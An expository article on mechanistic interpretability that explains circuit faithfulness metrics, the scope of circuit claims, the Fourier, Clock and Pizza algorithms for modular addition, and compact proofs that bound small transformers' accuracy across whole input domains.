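# How far a complete circuit explanation reaches: from one task's inputs to all inputs

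## What a circuit explanation says, and about which inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out the procedure a trained neural network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Nobody designs this procedure by hand. Training automatically adjusts the numbers inside the network (its parameters, or weights) until the outputs are good, and researchers have to recover the procedure from those numbers afterwards. They have made a lot of progress in a few cases. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two whole numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113) and reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm it learned. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released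 in 2019. They worked out much of how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and not "John", a task they call indirect object identification.

The addition task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. GPT-2 small accepts any text that fits its input window, but Wang and colleagues based their explanation on sentences from 15 templates.

The gap between the inputs researchers examined and those a network may receive matters a good deal for safety. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) expressed the hope that if researchers could list every feature of a network (every elementary concept it represents), they could begin to show that it has no circuit for, say, deliberate deception. Such an argument needs explanations that hold for the full range of ordinary inputs and for inputs outside it, but the detailed successes so far cover narrow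 tasks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach".

### Inside a transformer

Both networks are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Later parts of the network read from this sum and add their output to it. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream.

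An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the residual stream. In the sentence about Mary and John, a head at the final word can put most of its weight on "Mary" and copy the name to that position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

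After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

Much circuit research measures behaviour by the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. For the example sentence, it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The subtraction removes anything that raises both names equally, such as a component that makes names in general more likely at this point. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. They also point out that damage that lowers the wrong name's score increases the difference just as raising the right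 name's score would. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences, with the right name ahead in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 on a single sentence makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A network can be treated as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 attention heads. A full circuit explanation also describes what each part does, for instance "this head copies the name it attends to".

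Researchers test such proposals by interfering with the network while it runs. Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Replacing it with zero often works poorly, because later components may depend on the output's usual average value. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages instead. Averaging over a reference set of inputs removes whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant. Their reference sentences followed the same templates but contained three unrelated names, so the ablation removed the information about which name occurred twice but kept the information that a name stood in a certain place.

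The circuit therefore does not have to account for anything that is constant across the reference sentences. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by an OpenAI researcher who defends the goal of full understanding, reports a harder version of the test, in which the averages come from all of the pretraining text, not just the task. The researcher's team had trained the networks that passed this test from scratch to be easier to interpret, so the result does not transfer directly to networks such as GPT-2 small.

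Activation patching replaces a value inside the network with one from a different, real input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved value. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Patching in values from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead identify components that carry information about the language. A patching result is therefore about the difference between two prompts, and patching can't detect a component that behaves identically on both, however important it is.

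The direction of the patch also matters. Spoiling one component in a good run tests whether the behaviour needs it, while restoring one component in a spoiled run tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. If either of two heads can do a job alone, spoiling either one by itself changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only those experiments would conclude that neither head mattered.

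### What a faithfulness score measures

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything else and compare what is left with the whole network. Faithfulness is the closeness of the match. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full network and ∅ the network with the circuit's components ablated too. A score of 1 means the circuit alone matches the full network, and 0 means it does no better than the ablated baseline. Scores can fall above 1 or below 0.

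When m is an average over many prompts, a circuit can score well despite large errors on individual prompts. If the circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on half of the prompts and 2 too low on the other half, the errors cancel and faithfulness is exactly 1.

The score also depends on the method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in any ablation test, including the size of the units, the replacement value and the token positions affected. It notes that earlier studies had combined these choices in many different ways. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the metric and the way of corrupting prompts, and found that the resulting interpretations could differ widely.

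Even a high score under a sensible method does not show that the circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding (recalling which object is in which box) in equal parts, and searched for one circuit on the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate circuits put together, but its score did not show this. A high score also does not show that the circuit is the only candidate. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, under mild assumptions about local linearity.

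Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, the completeness criterion, to catch missing parts. It requires the circuit and the full network to stay similar when any set of the circuit's parts is removed from both. For example, a network may have two identical circuits, either of which can do the whole task. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. But when all of that circuit's parts are removed, nothing remains of the proposed explanation, while the full network still performs the task with the other circuit, so the explanation fails the test.

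A complete explanation accounts for all of the behaviour on its domain. A circuit can pass this test, whichever components are removed, without anyone knowing what its components compute. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running in all of their main experiments, so even if their circuit of heads had passed perfectly, it would not have described what the MLP layers do.

Researchers don't agree on how much description is enough. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a standard in *AlgZoo*, its January 2026 collection of tiny networks. ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the network's performance that is derived from the weights by reasoning, without running samples. A network is fully understood when the coincidences that the explanation has to take as given, counted in bits, don't exceed the amount of selection that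 training applied. By this standard, the largest network in the collection that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and ARC has so far failed on one with 432. Researchers on the ambitious side concede that existing techniques fall far short of full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests its author can devise.

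### Average, domain and global claims

Researchers have to choose the inputs for every test described so far. A task distribution is the procedure that generates the prompts on which they find and test a circuit. Wang and colleagues' procedure picks one of the 15 templates and fills it with random names, places and objects. The procedure determines which sentences can occur and how often each one does. A domain is a stated set of inputs, such as "all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112", and doesn't specify how often each input occurs.

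A task's name doesn't determine the content of a circuit explanation or the inputs it covers. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, on prompts that asked about the first object in a list. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth object, although both sets are called "entity binding".

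A claim about a circuit can have one of three scopes. An average claim is that the mean of some score s(x) is at least t over inputs x drawn from a task distribution. A domain claim is that s(x) is at least t for every x in a stated set S. A global claim is a domain claim in which S contains every input the network can accept.

If a rule predicts the network's output on 999 of the 1,000 equally frequent inputs in a domain, the average claim "the rule is right at least 99.9% of the time" is true, but the domain claim "the rule is right on every input" is false. A random sample of 100 inputs, drawn with replacement, will miss the exception about nine times in ten, and it takes roughly 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including it. The average also depends on how often each input occurs. If the exception comes to make up half of all inputs, the same rule's accuracy on the same network drops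 to about 50%.

Faithfulness, as researchers usually report it, supports an average claim. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching always depends on particular distributions of prompts and doesn't justify claims about behaviour outside them. For the addition network, a domain claim about all 12,769 pairs is close to a global claim, provided that inputs keep to the form the network was built for. For GPT-2 small, a domain claim is very far from a global claim, because almost none of the texts the model accepts resemble the 15 templates.

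### Correct output and correct explanation

Whether a network gives the right output on a new input is a separate question from whether the explanation still describes how it produces that output, though the two are often confused. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers and, according to the explanation, it adds the units, carries, and adds the tens. The network might give the right sum for some pairs because it memorised them in training, in which case the explanation is false for those pairs. For other pairs, it might follow the described steps but lose a carry, so the explanation is correct even though the sum is wrong.

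ARC's smallest worked example shows the latter case in a real network, which has 10 parameters and is meant to pick the smaller of two numbers. ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into regions and showed what the network computes in each. In two regions, the network multiplies the numbers by weights that differ by about one part in 2,000 before comparing them, so it errs when the numbers are almost equal, on roughly 1 input in 13,000. The explanation covers the errors as well as the correct answers and shows where the errors occur. An accuracy test on a few hundred random inputs would most likely have found no errors.

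*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) gives evidence for the opposite case, where the network handles new inputs but the explanation of it fails. The study trained transformers on balanced-bracket languages and code completion, then simplified their internal representations with common interpretability tools, such as clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of input than on tests of systematic generalisation. Sometimes the original generalised and the simplified version did not, and sometimes the simplified version generalised better than the original. Because the study tested simplified networks and not circuits, it shows that a network and a simplified account of it can generalise differently, but not how often this happens with circuits.

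High accuracy on new inputs is therefore weak evidence that an old explanation still applies to them. Repeating the interventions on those inputs gives better evidence. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying networks during training, warns that validating an explanation only on the distribution that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. It asks that explanations predict when a network will fail as well as when it will succeed. That kind of testing is still uncommon. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) reports that researchers had largely not examined whether a task's circuit changes when the task and method stay fixed and only the input distribution shifts.

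## Checking every input: modular addition

When a domain is small enough, researchers can establish a domain claim by running the network on every input. The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues is the best-known case with both such a check and a detailed account of how the network works.

The network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input always has the form "a b =", where a and b are numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer comes from the logits at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on all the others, about 8,900.

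### The Fourier algorithm

On a clock, three hours after ten is one o'clock, because the hand passes twelve and starts again. The network adds in a similar way, but it uses five circles at once, each with 113 positions instead of 12. On each circle, going from one number to the next takes k/113 of a full turn, where k is that circle's frequency. Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies, and in their main network they are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

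For each key frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the coordinates of a and b on the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers turn these into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
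3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). Since c is not an input, cos(wc) and sin(wc) can be fixed weights.
4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

If a = 100 and b = 50, the sum is 150, which leaves a remainder of 37. On the circle with k = 14, the number 100 is at about 140 degrees, 50 at 70 degrees and 37 at 210 degrees, so the angles add up correctly and the cosine for c = 37 is exactly 1. But one circle is not enough in practice, because eight steps at this frequency make almost exactly one full turn, which gives the wrong answer 45 a cosine of 0.998. At k = 35, 45 gets −0.990. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the cosines sum to 5 for c = 37 and about −1.97 for c = 38. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 21 and 53, with about 2.59 each. The sum depends only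 on a+b−c, so the right answer has the same lead for every pair, and this idealised version of the algorithm gets all 12,769 pairs right.

### Evidence that the network uses it

Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence. The first is that the network's weights and activations are periodic. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a non-negligible size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those.

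Periodicity alone is weak evidence of which algorithm the network uses. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) argues that a network that adds this way should also contain the product terms from step 2, which combine a factor from a with a factor from b. The addition network does contain them, which is the second line of evidence. The matrix from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 4 explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

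The third line of evidence concerns individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, an expression built from products of at most two sines and cosines, all at one frequency, explains more than 85% of the variance in activity. Replacing these neurons' activity with the fitted expressions didn't change accuracy.

The fourth is ablation. The researchers measured its effect on the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over pairs. A lower loss is better, and guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

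| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five cosines | 0.000000047 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 0.000000072 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The most informative replacement is the first in the table, which discards the 5% of logit variance that the formula doesn't explain. This improves the network's performance, so the unexplained remainder behaves like noise on this task.

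Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points. All four networks used the same algorithm, but each had three or four key frequencies, and these differed between runs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies in a simpler two-layer network to its random initial weights.

### Two mechanisms at once during training

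The network is simpler at the end of training than partway through. At first it only memorises the training pairs. To follow the change, Nanda and colleagues defined two further measures. Restricted loss is computed using only the key-frequency part of the logits, so it falls as the Fourier mechanism improves. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with that part removed, so it stays low as long as the network can answer those pairs from memory.

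Over the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the loss on the training pairs and the excluded loss both fell, while the loss on the test pairs stayed high. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, ordinary measurements showed almost no change, as the network still answered the training pairs correctly and the test loss stayed high. But the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually shifting from memory to the Fourier mechanism on pairs it already answered correctly. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the test loss dropped suddenly. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which removed the memorised part once the Fourier mechanism could produce the answers. Networks they trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation never showed this drop.

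In the middle period, both mechanisms contributed to the answers on the training pairs, but on other pairs the memorised part only made the answers worse. When the researchers kept just the key frequencies, the network generalised much earlier in training than the full network did.

A researcher who studied the network at that stage using only the 3,830 training pairs would have seen only correct outputs and found real Fourier structure. But they would have been wrong to predict that the network could add other pairs, because their explanation would have left out a second mechanism that mattered on those pairs.

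### What running every pair establishes

A computer can check the finished network without the Fourier explanation by running all 12,769 pairs and comparing each output with the true sum. The reported average loss is low enough to show that this check would find no errors on the test pairs. When a network's top answer is wrong, it gives the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.69. One such error among about 8,900 test pairs would make the average loss at least about 0.00008, over 300 times the reported value. Accuracy on the training pairs was already 100%.

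Unlike most averages, the network's average test loss rules out exceptions, because it covers every pair outside the training set and is too low for even one answer to be wrong. The test loss is lower still for the version of the network whose logits are just the weighted sum of five cosines, so that formula also picks the right answer on every test pair.

This kind of evidence involves no extrapolation, but it is only available when the domain is small enough to check every input. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. An explanation becomes useful when running the model on every input would take too much compute, for instance as part of a proof that covers many inputs at once.

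Even for the addition network, checking every pair of numbers does not cover every possible input. The vocabulary has 114 tokens (the 113 numbers and the equals sign), and the network has three positions, so there are 114 × 114 × 114 = 1,481,544 possible sequences. The addition task uses fewer than 1% of them. The network also produces logits for sequences such as "5 = 7" and "= = 12", although these have no right answer.

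The Fourier explanation doesn't automatically cover such sequences. Nanda and colleagues' account of the attention heads relies on the last token always being the equals sign. The vector at that position is therefore constant before the attention layer, and each head's choice between a and b reduces to comparing two values from a fixed table with one entry per number. That simplification doesn't hold if the last token is a number. Researchers could still easily run all 1.5 million sequences and record every output, but they would need a new analysis to explain the results.

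### Different algorithms with the same outputs

Correct answers on every pair are very weak evidence of how a network computes them, since a stored table of 12,769 answers would be just as accurate. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that trained networks can also differ in method. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms that both reach perfect accuracy. They called the one that Nanda and colleagues had found "Clock" and the new one "Pizza".

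The Pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 2 lies on the line from the centre to 12, as does the midpoint between 11 and 1. The midpoint between 5 and 7 lies on the continuation of that line towards 6. Each pair adds up to 12. In general, pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. It can do this using absolute values, which an MLP layer can compute easily. The Clock algorithm has to multiply a quantity from a by a quantity from b, and Zhong and colleagues attribute this step to attention.

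For one circle, the two algorithms give these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint falls at or near the centre and the algorithm can't distinguish the lines. On the clock face, 3 and 9 should give 12 and 2 and 8 should give 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The network compensates by using several circles that fail on different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%.

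They told the algorithms apart by examining the networks' logits as well as their answers. In the Pizza network, the right answer's logit depended strongly on the difference between a and b, as the formula predicts. They also compared how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The similarity between the two responses was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

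A test of fit could easily have been misleading, because the Pizza and Clock formulas overlap a great deal. With the Pizza network restricted to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. If logits follow the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula accounts for 8/π² of their variance, or about 81%. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the Clock formula explained 95%, more than exact Pizza logits would allow, which supports the original explanation. The network could still use a mixture, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks use the Clock method on certain circles and the Pizza method on the rest.

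Small design choices determined which algorithm appeared. Zhong and colleagues varied how far attention could depend on the input, from not at all to fully. The networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks switched at a different point. Many networks fit neither description. Embeddings formed clean circles in only 34% of the one-layer networks and in between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others, including networks with perfect accuracy on the validation pairs, arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyze in later work.

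### More general descriptions

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tried to describe all of these networks in a single framework. They started from the fact that the integers modulo 113 form a group under addition. A group is a set with a well-behaved way of combining its elements. Mathematicians can represent these elements as matrices, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. If the network multiplies the matrices for a, for b and for the inverse of c, the diagonal entries of the product add up to 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the quantity in step 3 of the Fourier algorithm.

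For addition, this describes the same mechanism in different terms, but it also led to a prediction about other groups. Chughtai and colleagues tested the prediction on the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the task is to combine two rearrangements into one. Two of the possible matrix representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only those two lowered the test loss by 70%. This part of their work is disputed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different kind of circuit, built from subsets of the group called cosets.

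McCracken and colleagues' own account starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to a set of candidates, and only one number is in both sets. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate versions of these sets. At frequency 14, the numbers 29, 37 and 45 are neighbours on the circle, and a neuron that responds to one of them will respond almost equally to the others. Neurons at another frequency respond to a different set of neighbours. The right answer is the number that is in the set at every frequency.

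This account also explains why networks need so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound on the number needed that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, it implies that four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than 10% of its own score. Nanda and colleagues' networks used three to five frequencies.

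The remainder account is compatible with both the Clock and the Pizza, which McCracken and colleagues treat as ways of carrying out the same abstract procedure. Because the account is more general, it predicts less. Someone who knows only that a network combines approximate sets can't say which pairs a single circle will handle badly. The Pizza formula does predict this, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed the prediction.

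Two networks can also use the same algorithm but spread it over different numbers of neurons, which makes them different circuits if a circuit is defined as a set of components. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and changed only how strongly each neuron's weights responded to errors. Standard training concentrated the Fourier algorithm in the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, while the modified training spread it over the equivalent of 254. Accuracy on unseen pairs was 99.8% with standard training and 97.6% with the modified training.

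### The dispute over the Clock

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) contradict an earlier account. They argue that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in ordinary training. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the values entering each group across every pair of inputs. These values should form a circle in a true Clock network, because attention has already added the angles, and a filled disc in a Pizza network, because the midpoints fall inside the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in both the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and similar patterns across hundreds of networks they trained themselves.

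They also prove that only two shapes are possible, the disc and the torus (the surface of a ring). The torus appears when a network keeps a and b separate until the neurons combine them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a suitable set of neurons in such a network also gives the right sum, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

The theorem is weaker evidence against the Clock than it seems, because it assumes that the input to each neuron is a wave in a plus a wave in b. This assumption already excludes the Clock, which needs products of the two at this point. The argument against the Clock therefore depends on measurements showing that real neurons fit the assumption. McCracken and colleagues report a good fit across many architectures and training settings, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in networks with full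 attention also receive a term that depends on a and b jointly.

Their own comparisons also show that the two types of network are not identical. They rate the difference between full and constant attention as very strong on the measure that compares responses to a and to b, although this measure can't classify every network correctly.

It is also unclear how far Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' result applies to the original network. Nanda and colleagues found that two of that network's four attention heads compute the products the Clock requires. They trained it on 30% of the pairs with strong weight decay, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained theirs on 90% with a very weak penalty. Zhong and colleagues showed that modest changes in design can change the algorithm, so a finding about one set of networks may not hold for the other.

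With a modulus of 59 there are only 3,481 input pairs, and researchers can record everything a network does on all of them. They can use these recordings to check whether products of a and b appear before the neurons in any given network. But researchers also disagree about how much two networks can differ inside and still count as using the same algorithm, and more data would not settle that.

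## Proofs that cover every input in a domain

Running a network on every input in a domain proves how it behaves there, but the proof is very long. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, and an explanation of the network can show how. For instance, if a network ignores the order of its inputs, one check can cover every order. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method for producing compact proofs, which take far less computation than running the network on every input.

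### Turning an explanation into a proof

The method combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads a network's weights and returns a number, b. The argument, which the researchers write once, shows that for any network of the same design, b is never higher than the network's average accuracy on the task. Combined with a record of the program's run on one network, the argument proves that this network's average accuracy is at least b.

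The argument has to hold for any weights, so the program can't rely on the explanation being correct. Researchers use the explanation only to decide which shortcuts are worth trying. If it is wrong about a network, the bound they get is low but still valid.

The program also has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Researchers assume that the rest of the network takes whatever values would do the most damage, whereas an ordinary ablation test replaces it with averages. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case method pessimal ablation. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5 over every wrong one. If researchers can prove that the rest of the network changes that lead by at most 3, the right answer must win. If they can only prove that it changes the lead by at most 6, they can't certify the input, even if the rest of the network is harmless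 in practice.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on small transformers with one attention head and no MLP layer. Each model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, few enough to run them all for comparison. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting points, and the models' average accuracy over all sequences was 0.9992.

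The explanation is that, from the final position, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, each step up in size multiplies a number's attention weight by about 3.4. A 40 therefore gets about 230,000 times the weight of a 30, but only 3.4 times the weight of a 39. In the sequence 39, 39, 40, 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention. Copying works less well for the smallest numbers. When the head attends to a number above about 6, it raises that number's logit more than any other, but for smaller numbers it often doesn't. Only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so this affects very few answers.

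The first shortcut uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Take the sequence 5, 20, 40, 12. Whether a wrong answer beats 40 depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. If 40 wins for both 5, 5, 40, 12 and 20, 20, 40, 12, it must also win for the original sequence, because the original's sum is the average of the other two. Position also has a small effect, so the program assumes the worst-case order. It therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the final one and one other. The number of checks grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

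The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Numbers well below the largest receive little attention, so the program groups them and uses the worst case. The final number also affects the logits without passing through the attention head, and the program replaces this effect with its worst value over all possible final numbers.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy bound (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
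|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step described below | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |

The last column gives roughly how many numbers a researcher would still have to measure to know the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation's structure is right. With no explanation, the researcher would have to measure 64 logits for each of the 2²⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than running every sequence and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof but lowers the bound by a further 25 points.

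Much of that loss comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of the network adds y to the right answer's lead and another part subtracts y, where y is a number in the sequence. The two effects always cancel. But a program that finds the worst case for each part separately will use y = 0 for the first and y = 63 for the second, and conclude that the lead could fall by 63. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking worst cases, which raised the sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

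The accuracy of the explanation also affected the bounds. Some sub-cubic proofs treat the whole table of attention scores as a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. These proofs tended to give tighter bounds for networks whose scores fitted that pattern more closely.

### What a bound of 0.9531 covers

An accuracy bound of 0.9531 means that the program certified the answer on about 16 million sequences and failed to certify it on about 787,000. The average accuracy is 0.9992, so a typical network makes about 13,000 errors, all of which must be among the uncertified sequences. The network therefore answers roughly 98% of the uncertified sequences correctly, but the proof doesn't show which ones.

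Gross and colleagues state the theorem as an average claim over equally likely sequences. But the cubic program gets this average by proving that the model's answer is right on particular sequences, so it also establishes a domain claim about the certified set. The guarantee holds on those sequences however often each one occurs. If a user sent only uncertified sequences, the guaranteed accuracy would be zero, although the actual accuracy might still be high.

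A proof can cover far more inputs than the number of checks it requires, which is its main advantage over testing a sample. This result is also unusually close to a claim about all inputs. The vocabulary contains only the 64 numbers, so the certified sequences are all the four-token inputs the network can receive. The modular addition network, by contrast, also accepts sequences that aren't sums.

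However, the theorem covers only the network's outputs, not how the network produces them. A proof that takes little compute and gives a high bound supports the explanation indirectly, because shortcuts that work are hard to find without knowing something true about the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to score explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

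### Why small errors produce empty bounds

Worst-case reasoning becomes much weaker when errors pass through several steps. Suppose 100 unexplained errors, each of size 0.01, add up in one value. If their signs are unrelated, most cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. In the worst case, all the signs match and the total is 1. If a second step adds or subtracts 100 such values, the typical error grows to about 1, while the worst case grows to 100. Each further step of this kind multiplies the ratio of worst-case to typical error by ten.

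Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single attention head, whose table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. The table is close to a single simple pattern, and so is each matrix. But when they simplified the matrices separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became worthless. Multiplying out the matrices avoids this, but it takes computation that the proof was meant to save.

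They couldn't find a short reason why the errors cancel, and they suspect that many networks don't have one. If so, researchers could understand everything systematic about a large network and still not be able to prove much about it, because the unexplained remainder would be random but too large in the worst case. An empty bound can therefore come from the method of proof as well as from a bad explanation.

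### Comparing rival explanations

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to examine the dispute over whether matrix representations or cosets explain networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer and found that all of them had the properties each side had described. But neither account specified how the neurons work together.

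Their own explanation fills this gap. In the most common representation, each rearrangement reorders five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, so a full set needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. Another four-dimensional representation needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons. This difference explains why networks learn the first representation more often than the second, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed.

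To turn this into a proof, the program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network treats every pair of rearrangements alike, so a single run gives the right answer's lead over the other answers for all 14,400 pairs. The program then calculates the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. For any pair where the lead is larger than this maximum difference, the real network must be right.

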